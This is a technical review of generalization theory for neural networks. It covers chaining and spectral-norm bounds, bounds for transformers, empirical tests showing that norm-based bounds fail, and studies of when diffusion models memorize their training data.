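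Richard Dudley's method from 1967, called chaining, uses covers of many radii at once: 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. It writes each function as a coarse approximation, plus a correction that leads to the next finer approximation, plus a further correction, until only a tiny remainder is left. The correction that leads to radius ε has size at most 3ε, because both approximations are close to the same function. At most N(ε)² different corrections of this kind exist. By Massart's lemma, they add at most 6ε√(ln N(ε) / n) to the complexity. The finer covers are much longer, but their corrections are much smaller. Adding up the steps gives Dudley's entropy integral. For functions with values between 0 and 1, in a class that includes the zero function, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, prove it in a form equivalent to

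Rad ≤ 4α + (12/√n) × the integral of √(ln N(ε)) from ε = α to ε = 1, for any α > 0.

For the linear class, √(ln N(ε)) is about B/ε, whose integral is B ln(1/α). With α of order B/√n, the chaining bound shrinks as (ln n)/√n, which is nearly the right rate. But its constants are still large. An added term of 0.02 now requires about 10^10 examples, ten thousand times more than the better answer known for this case.

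*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) gives proofs, verified by the proof checker Lean, of the Rademacher bound and the entropy integral. Doubts about applying these bounds are therefore about whether their assumptions hold and how large the bounds are.

### Deep networks and the product of norms

A standard deep network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, applies a fixed nonlinear function, and repeats this for L layers. The most common nonlinear function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and never increases the distance between two vectors. The matrices can increase distances, and a matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

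Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved a bound for networks that choose among several classes. Here the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Let s_i be the spectral norm of layer i's matrix. Let b_i be the sum of the lengths of the rows of that matrix after subtracting a reference matrix, which the analyst fixes before seeing the data. The network's spectral complexity is

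(s_1 × s_2 × … × s_L) × ( Σ (b_i/s_i)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

For inputs of length at most 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every γ > 0 satisfy

error rate ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + a term of order [ spectral complexity / (γ√n) + √( ln(1/δ) / n ) ],

up to logarithmic factors, including one for the width of the network. The norms can be those of the trained network, since the statement holds for all networks at once.

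Dividing the complexity by γ is essential. Doubling every weight in the last layer doubles all the margins without changing any prediction. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound that did not normalize the margins would be invalid, because anyone could improve it by rescaling the weights. In the spectral bound, the product of norms also doubles, which cancels the gain.

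The product comes from the way the proof builds a cover for the whole network out of covers for its layers:

1. For the first layer, make a finite list of matrices such that every permitted matrix gives nearly the same outputs on the training inputs as one on the list. Maurey's sparsification lemma supplies the list by approximating each matrix with an average of k very simple ones. The error falls as 1/√k, so a radius of ε requires k of order 1/ε². The number of weights affects only the number of simple matrices to choose from, and so enters through a logarithm.
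2. For each entry on that list, pass the approximate outputs to the next layer and make a list of matrices there. The lengths of the lists multiply, so their logarithms add up.
3. Track the error. A layer stretches the error it receives by at most s_i and adds its own approximation error. An error made at layer i can therefore grow by s_(i+1) × … × s_L before it reaches the output, and layer i's list must be more precise by that factor.
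4. Track the size of the signal too. The vectors that arrive at layer i may have grown by s_1 × … × s_(i−1), and larger inputs also require a longer list.

The factors from steps 3 and 4 together contain every norm except s_i, so the logarithm of the length of layer i's list is proportional to ((b_i/s_i) ∏_j s_j)². Dividing the permitted error optimally among the layers produces the powers of 2/3, and the entropy integral turns the resulting covering number into the bound.

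If a network has 30 layers, each with spectral norm 2, the product of the norms is 2^30, or about 10^9. The bound divides this product by √n, so offsetting it takes on the order of 10^18 examples, before any other factor is counted. If the reference matrices are zero, b_i is never smaller than s_i, so the remaining factor is at least 30^(3/2), or about 164. This raises the requirement to at least about 3 × 10^22 examples. If each norm were 1.1 instead, the product would be only about 17.

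These figures assume a margin of 1. A network that stretched all its inputs by 10^9 could also have very large margins, and the ratio of complexity to margin might then be moderate. But a spectral norm measures how much a matrix stretches inputs in the direction it stretches most, and real inputs need not point in that direction at any layer.

The choice of norm also matters. Another bound that Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin review limits the Rademacher complexity of L-layer ReLU networks to about √L × F^L/√n, where F is the largest Frobenius norm allowed for any layer. A layer's Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Multiplying a vector by the identity matrix leaves it unchanged, but at width 1,000 that matrix has a Frobenius norm of about 32, so F^L is about 10^45 for 30 such layers. The spectral complexity of the same network is about 160,000 if the reference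 matrices are zero, and zero if they are the identity. The identity is a sensible reference for residual networks because their layers make adjustments to their input.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky show that the Rademacher complexity of the class of all ReLU networks whose product of spectral norms is at most r grows at least in proportion to r. Any upper bound on the complexity of a class defined only by its norms must therefore include this product. The lower bound does not include the other factor in their upper bound, so that factor may be an artifact of the proof.

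### Transformers

For each token, an attention layer scores every token in the sequence and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Its output for that token is the weighted average of the vectors that represent the tokens. Learned matrices determine both the scores and the vectors.

Edelman and colleagues extended the layer-by-layer argument to transformers. The logarithm of their covering number contains the squares of the weights' norms, a factor that is exponential in depth unless the spectral norms are at most 1, and

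ln(nT),

where T is the number of tokens in a sequence. The cover has to be accurate on all nT tokens of the training set, but the list for a linear map grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. Attention does not spoil this, because an average of vectors with errors of at most ε also has an error of at most ε. A layer that added up the vectors could accumulate T such errors. With ten million training sequences, lengthening each from a thousand tokens to a million raises ln(nT) from 23 to 30, so the bound requires about 30% more data. The result assumes fixed information about token positions. If the network also learns a separate vector for each position, the dependence on T can become linear.

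Trauger and Tewari removed the sequence length from the bound. They observed that if the absolute values of an input's coordinates add up to at most 1, the input is a weighted average of the coordinate directions, their negatives and zero. Two matrices that nearly agree on every coordinate direction must then nearly agree on all such inputs. The cover therefore only has to be accurate at one point per coordinate of a token vector, however many tokens the training set contains. They also proved a version for inputs of bounded Euclidean length, which requires a limit on the sum of the absolute values of the matrix's entries.

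This limit can make the bound much larger. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) compares the two bounds for matrices of width m with a given Frobenius norm. In the worst case, Trauger and Tewari's bound is larger by a factor of √m, or 64 for a width of 4,096. Removing the sequence length only reduces another factor from about √30 to about √17, so it does not necessarily make the bound smaller.

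Later work uses the rank of the weight matrices, which is the number of independent directions in their output. Truong (2024), in *On Generalization Error Bounds for Transformers*, shows that the logarithm of the covering number for m × m matrices of rank at most r is at most r(2m − r) times a logarithm of 1/ε. For m = 4,096 and r = 64, r(2m − r) is about 520,000, while a full matrix has 16.8 million entries. The bound also grows much more slowly than 1/ε² as ε shrinks, so the entropy integral no longer produces an extra ln n. Truong's generalization bounds are for single-layer transformers. *Provable Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Nets* (2025) instead limits the effective rank of the attention weights that the network computes from its input, and obtains a bound that grows with the square root of that rank.

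Sakai and Imaizumi combine rank and norm in a bound for networks with many layers. They split each matrix into a few strong directions, which they cover by counting parameters, and a weak remainder, which they cover using its norm. The analyst can choose the best split for each matrix after training because the proof divides δ in advance among a fine grid of possible splits.

The gain is largest in the dependence on depth. If later layers can magnify an error by a factor of 10^9, the cover of an early layer must be 10^9 times as precise. In a norm-based cover, the logarithm of the cover's size scales as 1/ε², so this precision multiplies it by 10^18. In a parameter-counting cover, it adds only ln(10^9), or about 21, for each free parameter. The table compares the leading factors when every matrix has rank at most r and bounded spectral norm. C is the largest factor by which one layer can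 magnify errors. The last column gives the n at which the leading factor divided by √n equals 1, for m = 4,096, L = 30, r = 64 and C = 2, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Bound | Leading factor | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | C^L × L^(3/2) × √(rm) | 8 × 10^27 |
| Trauger and Tewari | C^L × L^(3/2) × m√r | 3 × 10^31 |
| Sakai and Imaizumi | √(rLm) | 8 × 10^6 |

The figures for the older bounds are worst cases because they come from converting the original norms into rank. Those bounds may be much smaller for particular trained matrices. Eight million is not a usable sample size either, since Sakai and Imaizumi expect the full bound to be vacuous once it includes the constants. Without the limit on rank, their leading factor is m√L, and its square in this example is 5 × 10^8, a third of the 1.5 billion weights in the network's matrices. The improved dependence on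 depth therefore comes from going back to parameter counting.

They also computed the leading factors for a family of small published BERT models, which are transformers that read text but do not generate it. Their factor grew more slowly with depth and width than that of Edelman and colleagues. Using rank alone was best for every matrix, so the option of balancing rank against norm did not help for these models.

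*Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (2026) improves the rate in n instead. It bounds the excess risk, which is the trained model's population risk minus the lowest achievable one, by a term of order 1/n, so halving the term takes twice the data instead of four times. Excess risk can shrink this fast because much of the random fluctuation in the average loss is common to the trained model and the best one, and cancels when the two are compared. A generalization gap can't, because it has no second model to cancel the fluctuation, which is about 1/√n for an average of n varying losses even when the model is fixed. The proof uses offset Rademacher complexity, which subtracts a penalty for large outputs from the signed sum.

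### What a vacuous bound can establish

A bound above 100% gives no information about one trained network, but it can still show that the class is learnable in principle. If the norms stay fixed, the added term goes to zero as n grows, for every data distribution. The finite-class bound already implies learnability for networks with 16-bit weights, so the newer theorems contribute by showing how the amount of data needed depends on width, depth and sequence length.

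Edelman and colleagues give an example in which this dependence is informative. The input is a string of T random bits, and the label is 1 if three particular bits, which the learner has to identify, are all 1. With 400 bits there are 10.6 million possible triples, and each label provides at most one bit of information, so any learner needs at least about 23 examples. With 400,000 bits the minimum is about 53. Transformers with small weights can represent such rules, and the upper bound on the number of examples they need also grows only logarithmically with T. The theorem's dependence on T is therefore close to the best possible, although its constants are too large to predict the number of examples.

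The bounds also suggest which quantities to measure, such as norms relative to margins, or rank. A quantity's presence in an upper bound does not prove that it affects real error, so experiments on trained networks have to test that. Comparing architectures by their bounds is even riskier, because the table's entries differ by a factor of more than 10^20 for the same network, and a difference between the bounds for two architectures may therefore come entirely from the proofs. A comparison is more convincing when the reason for the difference is clear, for example when attention averages errors that a sum would accumulate.

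None of these theorems describes how training chooses a model. Transformers with small weights can also represent a noiseless parity rule on three hidden bits, and the capacity bounds again require few examples. But finding the bits is much harder than in the previous task. Edelman and colleagues note that gradient descent on the full data needs on the order of T³ steps, regardless of the number of examples. In other cases, training may do better than the bounds suggest. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky acknowledge that they do not prove that SGD finds networks with large margins.

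These bounds depend on the data only through the size of the inputs and the training loss or margins, so a bound can stay large no matter how much data there is. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin consider a network that fits noisy training labels perfectly. Suppose each label is a true value plus random noise with variance 0.1, and the loss is the squared error. If someone measured new labels for the *same* inputs, the network would reproduce the old noise, and its excess risk on those inputs would average 0.1. The norm-based bounds they review make no assumption about how inputs are distributed, so these bounds also cover the repeated-input case and can never fall below 0.1. The network may still predict well on new inputs if it fits the noise with narrow spikes around the training points, but proving this requires facts about the input distribution. Language models are usually trained on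 most of their pretraining text only a few times and do not fit it perfectly, so this obstacle matters less for them. Worst-case guarantees for language models still have the general weakness that they ignore the structure of text.

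## Experiments that tested capacity bounds on trained networks

Most experiments that tested capacity bounds date from 2016 to 2020 and used image classifiers that are tiny by 2026 standards. They still matter because several exposed limits in a whole method of proof. A useful bound should at least shrink when the generalization gap shrinks, even if it isn't close to the true error, and many of the bounds did not.

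### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image networks on correct labels and then on random ones. Their main dataset was CIFAR-10, whose 50,000 training images fall into ten classes, such as airplanes and frogs. For the random-label runs, they assigned each image a random class and left the images, the network and the training settings unchanged. Nothing in an image then helps predict its label, so no method can average more than 10% accuracy on new images.

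A small version of Google's Inception network, with 1.65 million parameters, reached 100% training accuracy with both correct and random labels. Its test accuracy was 86% with correct labels and 10% with random ones. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fit 95% of the random labels.

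This result shows that a bound that depends only on the hypothesis class and the number of examples can't give a useful guarantee for this network. Such a bound adds the same term to the training loss for every distribution. When the labels are random, the training loss is zero and the population error is 90%, so the term must be at least 0.9, barring a very unlucky sample. The same term applies to the correct labels, so the bound can't guarantee an error below 90%, which random guessing also achieves. The network's actual error was 14%. A sharper proof for the same class would not help, because the 90% comes from the network fitting random labels and not from loose constants.

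Zhang and colleagues make the same point about Rademacher complexity, which must be close to its maximum of 1 for a class that can match random labels. They also apply the argument to uniform stability, which measures the most that replacing one training example can change a method's losses. Uniform stability does not depend on the labels, so it can't distinguish training on true labels from training on random ones either.

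Inception still fit the random labels perfectly when trained with weight decay, a standard method of discouraging overfitting by penalizing large weights. Another network, AlexNet, did not. Memorization also does not require a large network. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. For their cropped CIFAR-10 images, that is about 102,000 weights.

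The argument is weaker for a language model whose training data far exceed its capacity. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters can store at most 1.6 × 10^10 bits. Ten trillion random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 contain about 1.6 × 10^14 bits, so the model could memorize only about 0.01% of them. The experiment therefore does not rule out, for such a model, a class-based bound that counts tokens as examples.

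### Norm-based bounds that grow with more data

The random-label experiment did not rule out bounds that use properties of the trained network, such as its norms and margins, because these can differ between networks trained on correct and random labels. Zhang and colleagues already had some evidence against relying on norms. They fit a linear model on fixed features to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, choosing the weights with the smallest norm that fit the training labels exactly. Preprocessing the images reduced the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%, but the norm of the weights rose from about 220 to 390.

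In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) measured how norm-based bounds change with training set size. They trained fully connected networks of depth five and width 1,024 on MNIST, using SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and one image per step. Each run stopped when the network classified 99% of its training images correctly with a margin of at least 10. The table gives the measured growth rates and the changes they imply between the smallest and largest training sets.

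| Quantity | Growth with n | Change from 128 to 32,768 images |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | n^(−0.43) | falls about 11-fold |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | at least n^0.4 | rises at least 9-fold |
| Product of spectral norms | about n | rises about 256-fold |
| Norm-based bounds | at least n^0.68 | rise at least 43-fold |

The bounds were the spectral bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and a related one by Neyshabur and colleagues. Both shrink as n grows if the norms stay fixed, but here the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to n, so the bounds grew despite the division by √n. A bound that used the parameter count instead of norms would have fallen as 1/√n, because the parameter count does not depend on the amount of data.

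Nagarajan and Kolter found that the bounds still grew with the training set size n when they used larger margin thresholds. They also tried measuring distances from a point other than the starting weights, but this did not look promising because networks trained from the same start on two separate samples also moved further apart as n grew. The bounds behaved better when each SGD step used more images, so the growth is not universal. In the original setting, though, a developer who judged reliability by such a bound would have concluded that more data made the network worse.

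### A classifier that fails on reversed noise

Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a case in which no choice of norm can help. Each input has a signal part with a few coordinates and a noise part with D coordinates, where D is much larger than n. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part is Gaussian, with variance 32/D in each coordinate, so its squared length is about 32.

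A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step. Its signal weights become 2nu, and its noise weights become the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. The margin (score times correct label) then depends on the kind of example:

- On a new example, the signal contributes 2nu · 2u = 4. The new noise is unrelated to the stored noise, so its contribution averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 32√(n/D). If D is 10,000 times n, this is 0.32, and a wrong prediction would take a deviation of more than 12 standard deviations.
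- On a training example, the signal again contributes 4. The example's own noise vector is part of the noise weights and contributes about 32, so the margin is about 36.
- On a training example with the sign of its noise reversed, the signal contributes 4 and the noise about −32. The margin is about −28, and the prediction is wrong.

The classifier therefore labels nearly every new example correctly but mislabels every example in a copy of its training set with the noise reversed.

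Two-sided uniform convergence requires the training loss and population risk of every model in the class to differ by at most b. The analyst may exclude a fraction δ of training sets as unlucky, but must exclude the same ones for all models. Nagarajan and Kolter make the class as small as possible by including only the classifiers that training produces from the remaining sets.

Let S be a training set and S′ its noise-reversed copy. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so S′ has the same distribution as S. Each is one of the unlucky sets with probability at most δ, so the probability that neither is unlucky is at least 1 − 2δ, which is at least one half when δ ≤ 1/4. The classifier trained on S almost always has a population risk below some tiny ε and misclassifies all of S′, so some S must meet all these conditions at once. The bound has to cover that classifier on S′. Its loss there is 1 and its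 population risk is below ε, so b must be at least 1 − ε.

A bound that large is vacuous, even though every classifier in the class can generalize almost perfectly. Limiting the norms or any other property of the weights can't help, because the class already contains only the classifiers that training produces.

The loss on S′ is far above the population risk. This error is harmless, since users worry about a population risk far above the loss on the sample. The argument might therefore not apply to a purely one-sided bound, but existing proofs generally control both directions. Nagarajan and Kolter show that the problem extends to PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually stated in one direction. These bounds apply to a probability distribution over models and become looser the more it differs from a distribution fixed before training.

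Nagarajan and Kolter also found the effect in a trained neural network. The inputs lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and the network had to tell which sphere a point was on. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on about 4,000 to 65,000 examples, and its test error fell roughly as n^(−0.5), where n is the number of examples. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The new dataset had the same distribution as the original, but the network misclassified every point in it. Its decision boundary bulged around each training point far enough to include the nearest point on the other sphere. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD generally finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale and irregular close to the training data.

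### Objections and surrogate predictors

The reviews of *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* at NeurIPS 2019, a machine learning conference, were mostly favorable. One reviewer called the title's claim original but wrote, without giving a reason, "I don't think that the claim is correct". Another called the linear construction "a bit of a 'straw man'" because it used no regularization, which would have limited the norms. That reviewer raised the score after Nagarajan and Kolter replied that unregularized networks often generalize, but still wanted to know whether a very small amount of regularization would restore useful bounds. They acknowledge that their results do not rule this out. Another reviewer accepted the proofs but doubted that the examples were similar enough to real deep networks.

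Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, respond by applying uniform convergence to a different predictor, called a surrogate. They split the generalization gap of the trained model into three parts:

gap of the trained model = (its population risk − the surrogate's population risk) + gap of the surrogate + (the surrogate's training loss − its training loss).

In the reversed-noise example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a natural surrogate with only a few weights, so uniform convergence gives a small bound on its generalization gap. The surrogate makes no errors on training or new data, and the original classifier's population risk is at most ε higher. All three parts of the decomposition are therefore small. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered the same modified classifier and objected that a bound on it would not fully explain why the original generalizes.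 The objection still holds under the decomposition, because something other than uniform convergence must control the difference in population risk.

Negrea and colleagues also apply the method to linear regression with more features than examples. Suppose the labels contain noise with variance 0.1, and training picks the smallest weights that fit them exactly. The training loss is zero, but the population risk can't fall below 0.1. The surrogate is the model that the same training procedure would have found from noise-free labels. Its training loss on the noisy labels is about 0.1, and under suitable conditions on the features its population risk also approaches 0.1, so the gap between the two vanishes. An analyst can't compute this surrogate from the noisy data. It can explain the model's performance but would not by itself give a developer a numerical guarantee.

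### Ranking thousands of networks

Even a vacuous bound could be useful for comparing networks if it correctly ranked their generalization gaps. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested whether more than 40 complexity measures did this, using over 10,000 convolutional networks, in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. Their main analysis used 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven settings with three values each, including depth, width and learning rate. They trained the networks to nearly the same training loss, so that differences in training fit would not explain differences in the gap.

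Jiang and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The overall coefficient can be misleadingly high, since a measure that reflected only a network's depth and was otherwise random would score 0.36. They therefore also calculated the coefficient for networks that differ in only one setting and averaged it over the seven settings, which reduces that measure's score to 0.11.

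| Measure | All networks | One setting changed at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of the weights | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| True gap plus random noise | 0.71 | 0.49 |

Path norm combines the products of the weights along every route from input to output. Sharpness measures the smallest change to the weights that noticeably raises the training error. The last row is a benchmark that ranks networks by their true gaps plus noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The best sharpness measure did about as well as this benchmark when only one setting changed.

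The spectral bound ranked networks in roughly the wrong order. In this experiment, deeper networks had smaller generalization gaps but larger products of norms. This confirms that such bounds are a poor basis for choosing between networks. It does not contradict the theorem, since a loose upper bound can rise while the true error falls.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) objected that averages can hide systematic failures. For *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, they tested 24 of these measures on networks trained on CIFAR-10 or on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Each comparison involved two groups of networks that differed in one setting, such as a depth of two or three layers, with ten random starts per group. They discarded comparisons in which the difference in generalization was too small to distinguish from noise. Across more than 1.6 million rankings, every measure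 predicted the wrong direction every time in at least one comparison.

This standard is severe because one consistent failure counts as much as many. Dziugaite and colleagues defend it by arguing that a theory should hold throughout the range it is meant to explain, and they use the failures to find narrower ranges where a measure works. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of a larger training set. Some bounds based on Frobenius norms did not, mainly for small, shallow networks, which agrees with Nagarajan and Kolter's earlier findings. Norm-based measures did best when the learning rate changed. Most measures failed when depth changed, although a few based on PAC-Bayes worked for some changes in depth. The effect of width was hard to test because only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showed a clear difference in the generalization gap.

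In both studies, path norm and PAC-Bayes measures based on flatness, the opposite of sharpness, did well on average, while spectral measures did badly. On CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues found measures that predicted the effect of depth well, but Dziugaite and colleagues found none that did much better than a coin flip. Most networks in the earlier study used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, but none in the later study did. A measure's success may therefore not carry over even between similar image classifiers, and neither study tested language models.

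### Does classical theory already explain deep learning?

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that older theory explains the random-label result. He relies on PAC-Bayes bounds and on the countable-hypothesis bound, a version of the finite-class bound that divides δ unequally among hypotheses and underlies compression bounds. When hypotheses with shorter descriptions get larger shares, the bound no longer depends on the size of the class, so the ability to fit noise loosens the bound only if training uses it.

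Unlike class-based bounds, this bound distinguishes networks trained on random labels from those trained on correct ones. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits. A network that reproduces them all must have a description at least about that long, so the added term is at least √(166,000 × ln 2 / 100,000), or about 1.07. This makes the bound vacuous for random labels, as it should be. A network trained on correct labels can be much more compressible. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a model with millions of parameters to 16.6%, with at least 95% probability.

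Wilson also reproduces the supposedly mysterious behavior with simpler models, such as a polynomial of degree 150 fitted with a penalty that grows with the power of each term. The polynomial uses mostly low powers to describe simple data, but it can also fit pure noise perfectly. He accepts that other questions remain open, including why larger neural networks often end up more compressible than smaller ones.

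His argument doesn't refute Nagarajan and Kolter's example. Their classifier stores the noise of its whole training set, so it has a long description and a poor compression bound. Dropping the noise weights gives a short description and a good bound, but for a modified classifier. Whether this explains the original depends partly on what counts as an explanation. Someone who only needs a reliable system could deploy the compressed version, and the bound would apply to it directly.

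Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, raise a different objection. Classical theorems connect the simplicity of a *class* of models with a small generalization gap. Newer explanations rely on the simplicity of an *individual* model, such as its low norm or short description, and Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects this with generalization. The countable-hypothesis bound does not provide that connection, because it holds for any shares fixed in advance. An analyst who gave the largest shares to a few very complicated models would get equally strong guarantees for those. The bound is valid for the compressed model in hand, but it does not explain why models with short descriptions should fit real images or text so well, which depends on the data.

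In April 2026 the dispute widened to the prospects of deep learning theory in general. *Quick Paper Review*, a response to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, described pessimism about such a theory among AI developers and academic researchers. Critics then argued that the random-label experiment had shown that bounds based on the class alone fail, and that the 2019 results had shown the same for the norm-based bounds that followed. Defenders answered that an immature theory can explain only fragments, as physics did before its main principles were known. Some also pointed to work on Bayesian learning in which simple functions occupy more of a network's parameter space than complicated ones. Others replied that SGD is not Bayesian learning, and that a preference for some functions does not explain why those functions are good.

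The review's pessimism was partly retracted within days because of work on mean-field theory, which describes very wide networks through the average behavior of their units. Related work has produced a practical rule for transferring training settings from small networks to large ones. The retraction did not cover the older generalization bounds, since this work addresses different questions.

Research on worst-case bounds has since narrowed the set of models they cover. The May 2026 survey by Leroux and Marcus describes bounds that hold only for the part of parameter space that training visits on the actual data. The reversed-noise argument does not apply directly to these bounds, because a classifier trained on S need not belong to the set for S′. But the bounds must include an information-theoretic term for how strongly the visited set depends on the training data, and some also include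 a measure of the geometry of the training path, such as its fractal dimension. The most recent results replace the information-theoretic term with a stability assumption, roughly that changing one training example changes the visited set only slightly. To use such a bound for a large language model, a developer would have to establish that the model's training is stable in this sense.

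## How much data generative models need in practice

For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the worst-case rate for smooth densities implies that halving the error takes about 10^309 times as much data. Researchers can't measure that error for photographs, because the true distribution is unknown. They can measure how strongly an image generator depends on the particular images in its training set, and how well a language model predicts new text. Both improve with far less data than the worst case requires.

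### Two models trained on different faces

In *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) removed duplicates from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and drew pairs of subsets with no images in common. They trained one diffusion model on each subset and started both models from the same random noise. A model that has memorized its training set turns the noise into one of its training images, so two such models produce different faces. If both models have learned the same distribution, they produce the same new face.

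The subsets ranged from one image to 100,000. With up to 100 images, each model reproduced training images almost exactly. With 1,000, each generated face resembled a training image but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two models generated nearly identical faces that resembled nothing in either training set. Kadkhodaie and colleagues measured resemblance by cosine similarity, which treats each image as a list of pixel values and equals 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other. As the subsets grew, the similarity between the two models' outputs rose, while the similarity between each output and its closest training image fell.

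Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, replicated the result with 80-by-80-pixel grayscale faces and found similar behavior with two other training objectives. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, observed it early in training on four standard image collections. They used U-Nets (the convolutional networks of the earlier experiments) and diffusion transformers.

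When two models are trained on independent datasets, the average squared difference between their outputs is twice the variance, which is the part of the error due to chance in training. Close agreement therefore means that the variance is small, but it gives no information about bias, the error that both models share. For example, two models that had learned only the average face would be useless even though they agreed perfectly.

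Kadkhodaie and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They tested for bias on artificial images for which they knew roughly how well the best possible method would remove noise. Their networks were nearly optimal on images made of smooth regions with smooth outlines, but not on some images confined to a low-dimensional surface. For photographs, the main evidence of low bias is that the generated images look good.

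The agreement also weakens for fine detail. Pavlova and Wei added noise to clean photographs and compared the directions in which two models, each trained on 100,000 images, would move them. The directions agreed closely at high noise, but at the lowest noise level their cosine similarity was only 0.55. The outputs still looked alike because corrections at low noise move an image only slightly. These corrections matter more for removing faint noise from a medical scan. At a noise level of 0.05, the model barely brought images closer to the clean originals, and at lower levels it moved them further away.

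### Stopping before memorization begins

The number of images needed to avoid memorization depends on how long training lasts. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) trained two models on separate sets of only 2,048 faces. The models generated nearly identical images up to a certain point in training, after which each model's images became more like its own training set.

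Favero and colleagues also trained a network with half a billion parameters on between 2,048 and 16,384 images from CIFAR-10. At first the loss fell on both training images and new ones. Then the two losses separated and the model began to copy training images, after a training time roughly proportional to the number of images in the set. They counted an output as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. By the end of training, copies made up all of the output for the smaller sets and 1% for the largest.

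The model trained on 16,384 images scored best on a combined measure of quality and diversity when training stopped just before memorization would have begun, and there were no copies among the 32,768 generated images checked at that point. That result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a copying rate as high as one in 11,000, or about 90 per million.

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained models on sets of 128 to 32,768 small grayscale faces and measured when image quality levelled off and when copying began. Quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps regardless of the number of images, while copying began after about 300 steps per training image. A developer could therefore stop anywhere between about 100,000 and 300,000 steps with 1,000 images, or between about 100,000 and 3 million with 10,000 images. With fewer than about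 330 images, copying would begin before quality levelled off. Larger sets still delayed copying when every step used the whole training set, so that each image had appeared equally often. The delay is therefore not simply due to each image appearing less often in a larger set.

Stopping training early to avoid memorization can leave a model with only part of the distribution's structure. Favero and colleagues trained a model on strings from an artificial grammar, whose rules combine small units into larger ones at several levels. With a moderate training set, the model learned only the lowest levels before it started to memorize, but with a larger set it learned the whole grammar first. The agreement between models trained on 2,048 faces may likewise reflect only the features easiest to learn, so it does not show that 2,048 faces are enough to learn the whole distribution.

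A model can also stop copying without producing varied output. Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, found that, near the transition, models repeatedly generate certain images that are absent from the training set. One was a shirt with a single sleeve, from a model whose training images showed shirts with two sleeves or none. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, adds that wider networks need larger training sets to make the transition, because they can memorize more. Width seems to matter less for early stopping. Bonnaire and colleagues found that wider networks reach good quality sooner and also start to memorize sooner, by about the same factor, so the number of training images needed for a safe stopping period hardly changes.

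The same pattern occurs in text. Favero and colleagues trained a masked diffusion model with 165 million parameters on 64 to 1,024 Wikipedia passages, and memorization began after a training time proportional to the size of the training set.

### Training dynamics, architecture and data structure

A model that minimized its training loss exactly would copy its training set, so something must stop real networks from reaching that minimum. One explanation is that they learn broad patterns before they memorize individual images. Favero and colleagues analyse kernel regression, a simplified model that learns a set of fixed patterns independently. The time needed to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to its eigenvalue. Broad patterns shared by the whole distribution have eigenvalues that don't depend on n, the number of training images. To memorize, the model must also learn a narrow spike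 in the score around each training image. Only about 1/n of the data lies near any one image, so these spikes have eigenvalues of order 1/n and take on the order of n steps to learn.

This calculation agrees with the measured times, and Bonnaire and colleagues obtain the same two time scales from a different simplified model. Real networks change their patterns during training, which kernel regression does not allow. Favero and colleagues found the same scaling in small networks that do this, but have no proof for large ones.

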